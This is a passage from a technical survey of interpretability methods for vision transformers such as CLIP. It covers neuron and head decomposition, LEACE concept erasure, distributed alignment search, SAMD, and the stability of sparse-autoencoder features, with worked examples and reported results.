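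They also measured the neurons' full indirect effect, a more common experiment, by changing the neurons' activations and letting the change pass through the rest of the network. In layer 9, this left accuracy at 52.3%, compared with 29.6% when they removed only the second-order effects from the output. They attribute the difference to self-repair, in which later parts of the network compensate for the missing information. The first component of the full indirect effect explained only 11.0% of the variance. Second-order effects are therefore easier to interpret, though partly because they exclude more complicated effects within the network.

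### One neuron, several concepts

A single direction can represent several concepts. The researchers described each $r_n$ as a sum of text vectors, using ordinary matching pursuit with positive and negative coefficients. They needed about 128 descriptions per neuron to recover the original model's accuracy. Neuron 4 in layer 9 has a fairly clear theme, with "snowy" and "frost" among its top descriptions. Neuron 2914 mixes "motorhome", "yacht" and "cabriolet" with descriptions of a pinstriped suit and the neck folds of a bullmastiff.

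To test whether such mixtures affect the model, the researchers used them to fool it. For a pair of classes such as dog and deer, they found the neurons that most influence the choice between the two and collected those neurons' other concepts. A language model wrote scene descriptions that included these concepts, and an image generator turned them into pictures. The researchers removed any picture that showed the wrong animal or lacked the right one. On average, 22.7 of 100 pictures for dog and deer fooled CLIP, compared with 0.3 when the concepts came from random neurons. For the other four pairs, 5–8 pictures fooled it.

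The low success rates show that most of these overlaps are too weak to change a decision on their own, but they still limit what projectors can do. If one neuron writes yachts and convertibles along the same line, no projector can keep one and remove the other from that neuron's output. Separating the two requires combining that neuron with others, such as one that responds to yachts but not to convertibles.

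The approach also leaves out the effects that neurons can have on later heads' attention weights, which the formula treats as fixed, and on other neurons. Gandelsman and colleagues give the example of a neuron for "dog" that may stay inactive because another neuron writes towards "frog".

### Splitting a neuron's effect by head

*Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* extends the idea by splitting a neuron's effect into one part per attention head. In the convolutional CLIP it studies, a single attention layer follows the last neurons, so the paths from these neurons through the heads account for the whole output.

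Approximating every neuron-head pair by one direction left ImageNet accuracy at 70.7%, the same as for the full model. Approximating every whole neuron by one direction gave 66.9%, and using four directions gave 70.0%. One direction is enough for a pair because a given neuron enters a given head through one fixed vector, and the image changes only the amount. In a transformer, the second bracket in the formula above is likewise fixed for each pair of neuron and later head. A neuron's effect is therefore multidimensional in large part because many different heads use its output.

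Splitting neurons by head can also separate parts of a concept. One neuron responded to butterflies in general, while its path through one head responded most to clothes with butterflies on them. The neuron-head pairs were still polysemantic, but far more of them than of the neurons responded to a narrow range of images.

For vision transformers, this suggests a way to connect MLP blocks to the subspaces inside heads. Second-order effects already count as part of the heads' contributions, so adding a separate MLP subspace for them would count the same information twice. A better use of the neurons is to explain where a head's signal comes from. For the red channel of head 23.8, one could compute

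$$s_1\,(v_1\cdot w_n)$$

for every earlier neuron $n$, with the normalisation built in as before. A large value means that the channel turns much of that neuron's output into its "red" direction. If the neurons with the largest values responded to red things of every shape, the label would gain support from a second source. If many of them responded to tomatoes and fire engines instead, the channel would probably carry more than colour.

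## Finding subspaces from labelled images and interventions

A head's weights limit what it can write, but they don't identify the part of its output that concerns colour. Labelled images can help find that part. With a few hundred photographs sorted by the colour of the main object, one can compare the head's outputs and see which directions change with colour. Interventions provide a second kind of evidence, since one can edit part of the output and check whether the model's answer changes as expected.

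One head's contribution $c$ varies in 64 dimensions, so each method below can work with 64 coordinates. Let the columns of $U$ be the head's 64 writing directions, and let $y = U^\top c$ be the coordinates. A subspace of this 64-dimensional space with orthonormal basis $B$ corresponds to the subspace with basis $Q = UB$ in the full space. Changing $y$ to $y'$ changes the contribution from $c$ to $c + U(y'-y)$.

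### Class means and linear probes

The simplest method averages $y$ over the red images and over the green images and subtracts:

$$d = \bar y_{\text{red}} - \bar y_{\text{green}}.$$

Subtracting one group's mean from the other's cancels whatever occurs equally often in both, so the groups have to match in everything except colour. Suppose a head's first coordinate is +1 for red objects and −1 for green ones, and its second is +1 for round objects and −1 for square ones. If 80% of the red objects but only 20% of the green ones are round, the two means are (1, 0.6) and (−1, −0.6). Their difference points 31 degrees away from the colour axis, towards shape. Showing the same objects in both colours would solve this.

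A linear probe is a classifier that computes $w\cdot y + b$ and learns $w$ and $b$ from the labels. Its weights can point in a quite different direction from the mean difference. Suppose a head writes colour to its first coordinate and brightness to both, so that $y = (\text{colour} + \text{brightness},\ \text{brightness})$. If brightness is independent of colour, the mean difference is (2, 0). The best probe has weights (1, −1), because subtracting the second coordinate from the first cancels the brightness. Deleting the direction (1, −1) from the output would leave a component proportional to colour plus twice the brightness, so colour would remain partly readable.

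The mean difference thus describes the direction in which the head writes colour, which makes it a better starting point for a concept subspace than the probe's weights, which describe how to measure colour. Probes are more useful afterwards, for checking what can be read inside and outside the subspace.

### Readable directions that the model may not use

A probe learns from labels alone and ignores how the rest of the model uses the head's output. *LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) erased information about parts of speech from one layer at a time in BERT, a 12-layer language model. Erasing it from layer 11 harmed BERT's predictions most, although linear probes predicted parts of speech most accurately from earlier layers.

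Vision transformers show a similar mismatch. In *The Signs Were Always There*, Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026) reduced every coordinate of the residual stream to its sign and looked for coordinates whose signs agree across images of the same category. These signs were enough to detect 9 of 12 broad ImageNet categories in DINOv2 and 11 of 12 in a ViT-Base trained with labels. The researchers also used a classifier's weights to find which signs should push its decision towards each class. Adding that pattern during the computation always changed the decision to the chosen class, while adding a version with shuffled signs never did. The coordinates that best revealed a class and those that best controlled the decision were almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of 0.01–0.02.

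We would expect a pattern taken from the classifier's weights to control the classifier. The low correlation is more informative, but it compares only single coordinates, so a direction spread over many coordinates could still serve both purposes.

### LEACE: erasing a concept in one step

LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) uses both directions from the brightness example. It measures the concept roughly as a probe would and subtracts it along the differences between class means.

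Let $e$ be a label vector with one entry per colour, equal to 1 for the image's own colour and 0 elsewhere. Let $\Sigma_{ye}$ be the covariance between the head's output and this vector, and let $W$ be a whitening matrix, which rescales the outputs so that they vary equally in all directions. The formula is

$$r(y) = y - W^{+} P\, W\,(y - \bar y),$$

where $P$ is the projector onto the span of the columns of $W\Sigma_{ye}$ and $W^{+}$ undoes the whitening. In words, LEACE centres and whitens the output, keeps the part that correlates with the labels, converts that part back to the original scale and subtracts it.

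In the brightness example, LEACE subtracts $y_1 - y_2$ from the first coordinate. A red object with brightness 2 gives (3, 2), and a green one gives (1, 2). LEACE maps both to (2, 2), which removes the colour and keeps the brightness in both coordinates. An ordinary projector that deletes the first axis would map both to (0, 2), which also removes the colour but removes more of the brightness signal than necessary.

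After the edit, the average output is the same for every colour. Belrose and colleagues prove that this is exactly the condition under which no linear classifier can beat one that ignores its input, for any convex loss. The main step in the proof is that, by convexity, a linear classifier's average loss on images of one colour is at least its loss at that colour's average output. If all the averages are equal, the classifier can do no better than give the same answer for every image. Of all the edits that make the averages equal using a linear map and a constant shift, LEACE changes the outputs least in mean squared distance.

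As in the earlier count, linear erasure removes at most one dimension fewer than the attribute has values. Column $j$ of $\Sigma_{ye}$ is $p_j(\bar y_j - \bar y)$, where $p_j$ is the share of images with colour $j$. These columns sum to zero, so six of them span at most five dimensions, and erasing six colours leaves at least 59 of the head's 64 dimensions. If the six averages lie around a flat colour wheel, the columns span only two dimensions. For a concept with two values, LEACE removes at most one direction, as *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out.

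In BERT, erasing 18 part-of-speech tags removed 17 dimensions. The older procedure of deleting one classifier's direction after another removed 360 dimensions in 20 rounds and still left the tags partly readable.

### Why erasing a concept doesn't isolate it

LEACE's guarantee applies to what remains after erasure, so it covers a linear version of the third requirement for a concept subspace, but not the second, that other concepts be unreadable inside the subspace. Suppose a head writes colour and texture along one direction and has no information about texture anywhere else. Deleting that direction erases colour perfectly, but it also makes texture unreadable, so the direction isn't specific to colour. One could build a candidate subspace from the class means by taking an orthonormal basis of their differences, then test whether shape, texture or place is readable from the coordinates inside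 it.

The guarantee also applies only to the dataset as a whole. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* distinguishes this from erasure within each class of a task. If redness raises some coordinate by 1 for apples and lowers it by 1 for cars, the red and non-red averages over both objects can be equal. In that case LEACE leaves the coordinate unchanged, although colour can still be read from it among apples.

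Later layers may make a concept linearly readable again after a linear edit has erased it. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) used LEACE to erase a measure of spatial extent from the residual stream after a transformer's first block. One attention sub-layer later, a linear probe could read the measure nearly as well as without the erasure. This is less of a problem for a head's direct contribution in CLIP, because no later layer transforms that contribution.

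When erasure does change a model's behaviour, the change may come from damage to information other than the target concept. Belrose and colleagues removed part-of-speech information from every layer of the language model LLaMA-7B, which raised its prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. Removing random subspaces of the same size left the error at 0.69. A cruder eraser that doesn't correct for correlations between features raised the error to 3.24, so they would have overestimated how much the model depends on parts of speech if they had used only that method. Other variants of LEACE preserve concepts that correlate with the target (see "When concepts share directions").

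### Distributed alignment search

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, developed a method that looks for the part of a representation that changes the model's answer. Distributed alignment search (DAS) needs a prediction of what the model should do if one concept changed and the rest stayed the same. For one head, it works as follows:

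1. Run a base image and a source image through the model and record the head's outputs $y_b$ and $y_s$.
2. Multiply both by an orthogonal matrix $R$, which rotates the 64 axes without changing lengths or angles.
3. Replace the first $k$ coordinates of the base output with those of the source output.
4. Rotate the result back, insert it into the model in place of the base output and run the remaining layers.
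5. Compare the model's answer with the predicted one and adjust $R$ to reduce the error.

Only $R$ changes during training; the model's weights stay fixed. If the columns of $B$ are the first $k$ rows of $R$, the edit is

$$y' = y_b + BB^\top(y_s - y_b).$$

DAS combines two images' contributions in the same way that Guerner and colleagues did to break correlations, but it chooses the subspace by its effect on the model's answers.

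For example, a head with two output dimensions might write colour along (0.6, 0.8), with +5 for red and −5 for blue, and shape along (−0.8, 0.6), with +5 for a circle and −5 for a square. A red square then gives the output (7, 1) and a blue circle gives (−7, −1). If the red square is the base image and the blue circle is the source, a colour swap should make the model output "blue square".

Before training, $R$ might leave the axes where they are. Swapping the first coordinate then gives (−7, 1), which has −3.4 along the colour direction and +6.2 along the shape direction. The model would see something like a blue circle, so the swap has changed the shape too. The wrong answer produces an error, and training rotates the axes until

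$$R = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.8 \\ -0.8 & 0.6\end{pmatrix}.$$

In the new coordinates, the red square is (5, −5) and the blue circle is (−5, 5). Replacing the red square's first coordinate with the blue circle's gives (−5, −5). Rotating back gives (1, −7), which is what the head writes for a blue square.

A red square and a blue square would have been a less informative pair. They differ only in colour, so replacing the head's whole output would also turn one into the other, and nothing in training would exclude shape from the subspace. Pairs that differ only in colour are useful for clean mean differences, but DAS also needs pairs that differ in other ways.

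The number of dimensions $k$ must be either chosen or learned. Geiger and colleagues tried several sizes, while *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) learns a mask that sets the size during training. The benchmark *MIB* (2025) learns only the $k$ directions of the subspace instead of the full rotation. For a five-dimensional subspace of a 64-dimensional head, that means learning 320 numbers instead of 4,096. With several concepts, each can have its own block of coordinates, and *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes leaving another block for activity that doesn't affect behaviour.

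### What a successful swap does and doesn't establish

Geiger and colleagues score a subspace by interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the model gives the predicted answer. They trained a small network with 16 neurons per layer to decide whether two pairs of objects have the same relation, for instance whether the objects match in both pairs. DAS found subspaces for the two relations with 100% accuracy, while a brute-force search over groups of individual neurons reached at most 60%. In layer 9 of BERT, on a language task, DAS reached 100% and the best groups of neurons reached 56%.

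They also tried to split the subspaces further. In the small network, the subspace for whether two objects match couldn't be broken down into the objects' identities. In BERT, a subspace that seemed to hold the relation between two words, such as "dog" implying "mammal", split almost perfectly into one part for each word. It had passed the swap test at 100% without containing the relation itself. A colour subspace could be misleading in the same way if it stored the identities of objects and later layers computed the colour from them.

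DAS may also succeed just because it searches a large space. In small untrained networks, which answer at chance, it couldn't raise the accuracy of swaps, but accuracy rose as the hidden layer became orders of magnitude wider than the 16-dimensional input. Geiger and colleagues take the results as a sign that DAS can't build new behaviour from random structure, but the rise in accuracy also suggests caution with wide layers. Such accidental success is less likely in a head, which has 64 dimensions, but the misleading swaps covered in "Testing whether a subspace isolates a concept" are still possible.

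An intervention on a single head can fail to change the model's answer even if the subspace is exactly right. For example, if 20 other heads also write colour, replacing "red" with "blue" in just one head may have too little effect. Researchers would then have to swap the colour parts of several heads together, each with its own $B$, or measure the shift in the model's scores instead.

### Colour and shape subspaces in vision transformers

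In *Beyond the Doors of Perception*, Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues (2024) made the most direct use of DAS on colour and shape in vision models. They drew objects in 16 colours and 16 shapes, aligned them with the patch grid, and fine-tuned vision transformers to judge whether two objects were the same. CLIP and DINOv2 reached at least 97% accuracy on new images.

To test for a colour subspace, the researchers took an image of two objects that differed only in colour. They replaced the colour part of the representation with that from another image, so that the objects should now match. The swap had worked if the model changed its answer to "same". DAS found separate linear subspaces for colour and shape in the early layers of both models, and the researchers could change one property without disturbing the other.

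Lepori and colleagues also inserted artificial colours into both objects. In the early layers of CLIP, the comparison still worked well for sums of real colour vectors and to some extent for mixtures of two, but not for random vectors. The model had apparently learned to recognise equal values only within the range that real images produce.

This is good evidence that colour and shape can have separate, usable subspaces in a vision transformer. However, these subspaces are in the residual stream, which adds together the outputs of many heads and MLP blocks. The researchers chose the residual stream because it is the recommended place for DAS, following criticism that the method can be too flexible. Their models were also fine-tuned on simple drawings for a task that rewards separate access to colour and shape. One could trace the colour subspace back to components by measuring how much each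 earlier head writes into it, but those heads may write other things there too. *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (2025) also swaps activations between images in a vision encoder, but it swaps whole vectors at layer outputs and doesn't learn a subspace.

### Relevant subspaces

Labels for colour or shape aren't always available. The methods in *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues, 2022) need only a prediction to explain, such as a network's score for "basketball". They rotate a layer's activations to separate directions that matter for this score from those that don't.

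For a head's output $y$, let $g$ be a vector that records how strongly the score responds to each coordinate. The relevance of a subspace with basis $B$ is

$$R_B = (B^\top y)^\top (B^\top g).$$

Principal relevant component analysis (PRCA) finds the subspace with the highest average relevance, which is spanned by the leading eigenvectors of $\mathbb{E}[y g^\top + g y^\top]$. Suppose one coordinate varies between −3 and 3 but has no effect on the score, while another varies between 1 and 3 and determines the score. PCA picks the first coordinate, while PRCA picks the second.

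Disentangled relevant subspace analysis (DRSA) divides the space into several perpendicular subspaces. It favours subspaces that are highly relevant for some images, and it balances the total relevance between them so that no single subspace accounts for all of it. Four subspaces for "basketball" responded to the court, the players' outfits, their faces and the ball.

Chormai and colleagues tested such divisions by removing image patches in order of relevance, with one ordering per subspace, and measuring how quickly the class score fell. Lower numbers in the table mean the score fell faster. All three models are convolutional networks.

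| Division into four subspaces | VGG16 | NFNet-F0 | ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.07 | 3.39 | 3.23 |
| Same objective, without the model's response | 3.20 | 1.96 | 2.40 |
| DRSA | 2.81 | 1.96 | 2.16 |

Most of the improvement over random subspaces comes from the structure of the activations. Information about the model's response helps further in two of the networks and makes no difference in NFNet-F0.

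VGG16 tends to recognise cartons by the Chinese watermarks that appear on many photographs of them. One of DRSA's four subspaces for "carton" captured the watermark. When the researchers added watermarks to a quarter of the images of similar objects, accuracy fell from about 82% to 76%. They recovered 3.6 points by subtracting the subspace's relevance above its usual level from the carton score. They subtracted only this excess because the subspace also held contributions unrelated to the watermark. In a test with six kinds of butterfly, one subspace responded to yellow surfaces and another to white dots, each a feature shared by two species. These are the kinds of concepts we hope to find, but the researchers identified them by looking at heatmaps and didn't test for leakage.

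The main experiments use whole layers of convolutional networks, and PRCA doesn't carry over directly to a head's direct contribution in CLIP. If we hold the normalisation fixed, the match with a given sentence is a linear function of the contribution, so $g$ is the same for every image. PRCA's leading direction then lies halfway between $g$ and the head's average output, so it reveals little about how that output varies. PRCA is more useful when $g$ includes the head's effects through later layers, because these differ from image to image.

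### SAMD: matching a concept vector to heads

Scalable Attention Module Discovery (SAMD), the method in *From Concepts to Components*, begins with a vector $v$ for a concept and looks for heads that write in its direction. For text, $v$ can be a difference of means or a direction from a sparse autoencoder. For an image class, it is the class's row in the classifier's weight matrix. Each head's score is the average cosine similarity between its contribution and $v$ over examples of the concept:

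$$s^{l,h} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\cos\left(c_n^{l,h},\, v\right).$$

The method picks the heads with the highest scores and multiplies their contributions by a single factor.

In the language model Gemma-2-2B-IT, inverting five heads for "French" reduced the share of French answers to French questions from 85% to under 2%. Inverting the heads for "San Francisco" had a broader effect, and the model listed New York and London as cities in California. The researchers suggest that the starting direction might represent more than one concept.

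They also tested SAMD on a ViT-B/32 trained to classify ImageNet photographs, using 200 training images and three heads per class. As they lowered the factor from 1 to −1, the model's accuracy on the chosen class fell to 0%. On average it still recognised the other classes well, but for some target classes the overall error rose more, perhaps because the model also became worse at recognising similar classes.

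SAMD selects whole heads rather than subspaces, and the factor rescales everything a selected head writes. A head can score highly even if it also writes other concepts. SAMD also doesn't subtract the average contribution, so a head with a constant offset along $v$ can score highly on every image, even if its output doesn't vary with the concept. As with Head Pursuit, one could instead rescale only part of the output, in this case the component along the projection of $v$ into the head's 64-dimensional output space.

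### Edits inside single vision-transformer heads

No known study from 2025 or 2026 applies LEACE or DAS to the output of a single vision-transformer head, though one may exist. Related work either probes heads without editing subspaces or edits something larger than a head. *Diagnosing and Correcting Concept Omission in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers* (2026) trains linear probes on single heads to detect whether a concept is present, but in models that generate images. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) uses labels to pick out features that are more active when a misleading cue is present, but these features describe whole layers.

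In the closest example, *Debiasing CLIP*, Yeo, Mao and colleagues (2025) used labels to reduce CLIP's reliance on backgrounds when it distinguishes waterbirds from landbirds. They compared the heads that dominate CLIP's wrong answers with those that dominate its right ones, using images in which the background conflicts with the bird. They treated the heads more prominent in the errors as background heads and mean-ablated them entirely. They strengthened particular directions in the heads more prominent in the correct answers.

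To find these directions, GPT-4o listed visual differences between the two classes, and the researchers subtracted the text vectors of contrasting descriptions to get a unit vector $u$. With $z$ for a head's contribution in the joint image-text space, the edit is

$$z' = z + u\,(u\cdot z),$$

which doubles the part of the contribution along $u$ and leaves the rest unchanged. This is an edit to a one-dimensional subspace of a head's output, but the direction comes from text, and the labels only determine which heads to edit. Nor is the direction necessarily free of the misleading cue. The paper's own example of a contrasting pair is "water background" and "land background", which describes the scenery and not the bird.

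Yeo and colleagues report that both kinds of edit together improve worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the subgroup where the model does worst, by more than 50% over other methods that need no training. Gentile and colleagues also edited parts of heads for this task, using directions from the weights rather than from labelled images, and did better than removing whole heads chosen with TextSpan.

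The missing experiment looks feasible with existing tools. Lepori and colleagues' drawings can show every shape in every colour, so that differences between the colour means don't reflect shape. One could record the outputs of CLIP's four colour-dominated heads on these drawings, compute a colour subspace for each head from its colour means, and swap the outputs' components in all four subspaces between images that differ in both colour and shape. The test would be whether CLIP's match with "a blue square" rises while its match with "a blue circle" doesn't.

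## Finding subspaces without labels

Labels only help find concepts that someone has already thought of, but a head may also separate properties that nobody thought to label, such as glossy surfaces from matte ones or daylight from lamplight. Some methods therefore look for structure in the model without using labels. Sparse autoencoders rewrite outputs as sums of a few learned directions, neighbour distance minimisation divides a space into subspaces, and parameter decomposition divides the weights.

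### From a sparse autoencoder to a subspace

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to reproduce its input using only a few of its many internal units, called features. Applied to one head, its input would be the 64 coordinates $y$ from the previous section. A common version computes

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(y-b)\big), \qquad \hat y = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b .$$

The encoder $W_{\text{enc}}$ gives every feature a score. The TopK rule keeps the $k$ highest scores and sets the rest to zero. The decoder multiplies each remaining score $z_j$ by that feature's decoder direction $d_j$, a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, and sums the results. Training adjusts both matrices and the offset $b$ to minimise the squared error $\lVert y-\hat y\rVert^2$. Another version sets only negative scores to zero and adds a penalty $\lambda\sum_j |z_j|$ to the loss, so the number of active features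 can vary between images. Both versions usually have far more features than dimensions, to allow for superposition (see "When concepts share directions").

Suppose a head's output has three dimensions. The head writes red, green and blue in the first two, along the corners of the triangle from earlier, and stripes along the third. The decoder directions are (1, 0, 0), (−0.5, 0.87, 0), (−0.5, −0.87, 0) and (0, 0, 1). A striped red object gives the output (2, 0, 3). If the encoder uses the same four directions, the scores are 2, −1, −1 and 3. With $k=2$, the autoencoder keeps red at 2 and stripes at 3, which reproduces the output exactly. The three colour directions span a plane, and an orthonormal basis for that plane gives the projector for colour.

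In a real head, the full span is likely to be too large. Sixty-four colour features in general position would span all 64 dimensions, leaving no room for anything else. A remedy is to weight each direction by how strongly its feature is active and keep only the leading eigenvectors of

$$M_{\text{colour}} = \sum_{j\in\text{colour}} \mathbb{E}[z_j^2]\; d_j d_j^\top .$$

Oldfield and colleagues applied the same covariance idea to word classes, with words in place of features. One could also subtract the matching sum for features outside the colour group, to avoid directions that those features share.

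Removing the colour features from the reconstruction differs from projecting out their span. Suppose red lies along the first axis and a "tomato" feature points along (0.8, 0, 0.6). If the autoencoder identifies the tomato feature correctly, deleting the red feature leaves it intact, whereas projecting out the colour span removes its 0.8 component. An autoencoder can therefore separate overlapping concepts that no projector can, but only where its encoder assigns the right features. It also doesn't give a simple linear subspace, and any part of the activation it fails to reconstruct belongs to no feature.

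### Most vision autoencoders cover whole layers

Autoencoders for vision transformers usually take their inputs from the residual stream. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses patch tokens after a chosen layer, and *Improving Sparse Autoencoder with Dynamic Attention* (2026) uses the stream near the end of CLIP's ViT-B/16. Like Lepori and colleagues' colour subspace, a feature found there does not belong to any single component.

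*Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* uses a method better suited to searching inside heads. It trains a sparse transcoder, which is like an autoencoder but predicts a quantity computed later in the network instead of reconstructing its input. Each head's output has its own encoder, and a single decoder predicts the whole attention layer's output from all the features together. Earlier work used one encoder for the concatenated outputs of all the heads, so a feature could mix several heads.

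The researchers wanted to find heads that respond to printed words, because CLIP may classify a cat as a goose if someone writes "Goose" across the picture. For each feature, they collected the images that activate it and measured how similar those images are according to CLIP. The score is high when the images share a kind of object and low when they share only a printed word, since they otherwise look different. A second score measures how much each feature depends on the patches that contain text. Most heads at the extremes had mostly one type of feature, and the researchers left the heads in between unlabeled.

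The researchers then shifted the attention of the word-reading heads from the image patches to the class token. Across five CLIP models and four benchmarks, this improved accuracy on images with misleading text by up to 46.9% and lowered accuracy on ordinary images by at most about 1%. The intervention acts on whole heads, so the features are again used to choose heads rather than split them into parts.

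The shared decoder also makes the features awkward to reuse as subspaces, because a feature that only one head can activate may still have a decoder direction outside that head's 64-dimensional output space. If two heads often respond to the same images, training may attribute one head's output to the other's features. It would be cleaner to train a separate decoder for each head to reproduce only that head's contribution. In language models, *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) works with features of single heads' outputs.

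The head may not be the best unit, however. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) added up the contributions within each of a vision transformer's 12 heads per layer and measured how unevenly the totals were distributed across heads. The totals were only slightly more uneven for real heads than for random groups of dimensions, and the difference was well within the variation between images. The paper concludes that heads are "minimally specialized". However, this test measures whether a few heads dominate, so 12 equally active heads with different roles would also look unspecialised. Still, if the dimensions that matter for a concept are scattered across heads, an autoencoder for one head will recover only part of the concept.

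### Steering CLIP with layer features

*Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* measures in the most detail what layer features can control. The researchers trained autoencoders on the residual stream of every layer of CLIP's ViT-B/32, with 49,152 features for 768 dimensions. An image token typically activated 300–700 features, compared with 20–50 for a token in GPT-2. Either image tokens carry more information than text tokens, or these autoencoders use more features to represent the same amount of information.

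The researchers tested each feature by setting its activation to a high value on all patches and measuring how CLIP's output shifted among 5,000 words. In a sample of 12,000 features from the last layer, 1,322 passed the threshold for steerability, and about 100 concentrated all the probability on one word. Features gave access to about 11% of the vocabulary, compared with about 1% for the model's original neurons. The proportion of steerable units was similar for both, so much of the gain comes from having more features than neurons.

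A high score doesn't guarantee that a feature represents a single concept. The researchers point out that a feature could promote "carrot" and "organization" equally and still count as steerable. Many other features spread their effect over hundreds of words or had almost no effect, perhaps because they work only in combination.

They also used the features to weaken misleading cues, by setting to zero those that were more active when the cue was present. Worst-group accuracy rose from 77.8% to 81.1% on CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits where hair colour is a misleading cue for gender, and from 22.4% to 24.6% on Waterbirds, where the cue is the background. Removing individual neurons in the same way never helped on Waterbirds and added at most about one point on CelebA. When they allowed accuracy on other groups to fall by up to four points, removing features raised worst-group accuracy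 to 86.7% on CelebA and 36.6% on Waterbirds. All these results are the best among 12 layers, and only some of the layers gave a gain on Waterbirds.

The same study's defence against misleading text comes close to building a subspace. It starts with features that respond more when there is writing on the image, then adds any feature whose decoder direction has a cosine similarity above 0.2 to one of them. Setting the resulting 495 features to zero raised accuracy on three benchmarks (from 0.66 to 0.72, from 0.63 to 0.67 and from 0.54 to 0.79) and lowered ImageNet accuracy by 0.7 percentage points. The 495 directions could span nearly two thirds of the 768 dimensions. The edit is selective because only some of these features are active on any one image, so projecting out their full span would remove much more.

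Steering can also work without labels for the cue. *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) trained a separate autoencoder for each dataset on the final class token and used the features to steer CLIP. In ViT-L/14, this improved accuracy on all three datasets tested, though by less than in the smaller ViT-B/16. Better accuracy is only weak evidence that a feature carries one concept.

### The residual replacement model

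Kim, Kim and colleagues connected features across layers in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (NeurIPS 2025). Their unit of analysis is again the residual stream. They trained TopK autoencoders on each layer of DINOv2, CLIP and a ViT trained with labels, and interpreted 6,600 features by hand. In a blind comparison, people unfamiliar with the field found the features in every layer easier to interpret than the neurons.

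Colours and lines dominated the early layers, and objects became more common later. One circuit, a chain of features that leads to a decision, shows how the labelled ViT recognises a Granny Smith apple. Features for green appear in layers 0–5, features for round shapes in layer 6, and features for round fruits in layer 8. By layer 9, colour and shape have merged into one feature specific to Granny Smiths. A colour subspace may therefore be easiest to find in early layers, although in CLIP the late attention layers have most of the direct effect on the output.

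To build such circuits, Kim and colleagues average each feature's activity over all tokens and use gradients to estimate how much the feature influences those in the next layer. They test the circuits by removing either the chosen features or everything else. The connections skip over the heads and MLP blocks that produce them, and they acknowledge that their method captures these modules' roles only indirectly.

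The researchers tested debiasing on seven ImageNet classes with known misleading cues. For example, photographs of freight cars often show graffiti, and one feature for graffiti fed into the feature for "freight car". For each class, they found the misleading feature in the circuit of a single image and ablated it. The main measure is the area under the curve (AUC), which here is the chance that an image of the real object scores higher than an image with only the cue.

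| Model | Accuracy | Mean AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.849 | 0.854 |
| One feature per class removed | 0.848 | 0.904 |
| SpuFix, which analyses each class's whole training set | 0.848 | 0.917 |

Removing one feature achieves most of SpuFix's improvement with far less data. Seven classes are a small sample, though, and the cues are visible objects or markings that a person can recognise in a circuit. An attribute such as colour would be harder to remove this way because its many values are spread over many features.

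### Unstable and split features

If two autoencoders trained on the same data find different features, it's unclear which features describe the model. *Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) measured the agreement between two runs by matching their directions as well as possible and averaging the cosine similarities of the pairs. For TopK autoencoders with 2,000 features on DINOv2, the average was 0.54. For one of the most important "rabbit" features in one run, the closest match in another run had a cosine similarity of 0.58.

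Fel and colleagues take this to mean, as a first approximation, that only half the concepts survive a second run. An average of 0.54 could equally come from every direction turning by about 57 degrees. For concept subspaces, that difference matters. Suppose one run finds the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another finds (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). The best matches have a similarity of only 0.71, but the two pairs span exactly the same plane. One should therefore compare spans as well as features. For bases $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ of two $k$-dimensional subspaces, the overlap

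$$\frac{1}{k}\lVert Q_1^\top Q_2\rVert_F^2$$

is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular. A colour subspace could be stable across runs even if no single colour feature is.

Fel and colleagues made the decoder directions more stable by requiring each one to be a weighted average of real data points, with positive weights that sum to 1. In practice, they averaged the centres of 32,000 clusters of data points and allowed a small deviation from that average. This raised stability from 0.54 to 0.93, while the share of variance explained stayed at about 89%. Older matrix factorisation methods were just as stable but explained only 55–67% of the variance. In a separate test with collages of known objects, the new method identified which objects were present with about 94% accuracy on DINOv2, compared with 81% for TopK.

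Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, attribute the gain in stability to the starting point. Every archetypal run began with the same cluster centres as its dictionary, so any two runs agreed perfectly before training. The ordinary autoencoders had started from different random directions. Brzozowski and Chung trained both kinds on DINOv2 patches from photographs of rabbits and measured the average cosine distance between matched directions, so lower is more stable:

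| Autoencoder | Starting dictionary | Distance between runs | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Random | 0.433 | 57.3% |
| Archetypal | Same cluster centres | 0.243 | 54.2% |
| Ordinary | Same cluster centres | 0.068 | 57.0% |

An ordinary autoencoder with the shared start was more stable than the archetypal one. When both kinds were trained from random starts in a language model, the distance between archetypal runs fell from about 0.88 to 0.35 during training, while the distance between ordinary runs fell to 0.17. Cluster centres can also look similar merely because they all lie far from the origin in the same direction. In DINOv2, subtracting the mean reduced the average similarity between centres from 0.30 to zero.

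This is a strong objection to the claim that the constraint itself makes independent runs converge. But the vision test uses only one class of images, and the random-start comparison comes from one layer of a language model. The critique also doesn't cover the collage test, and Brzozowski and Chung leave open whether the constraint has other benefits. Before trusting a colour subspace, it helps to repeat the search from different random starts, because a fixed start can reproduce the same accidental result every time.

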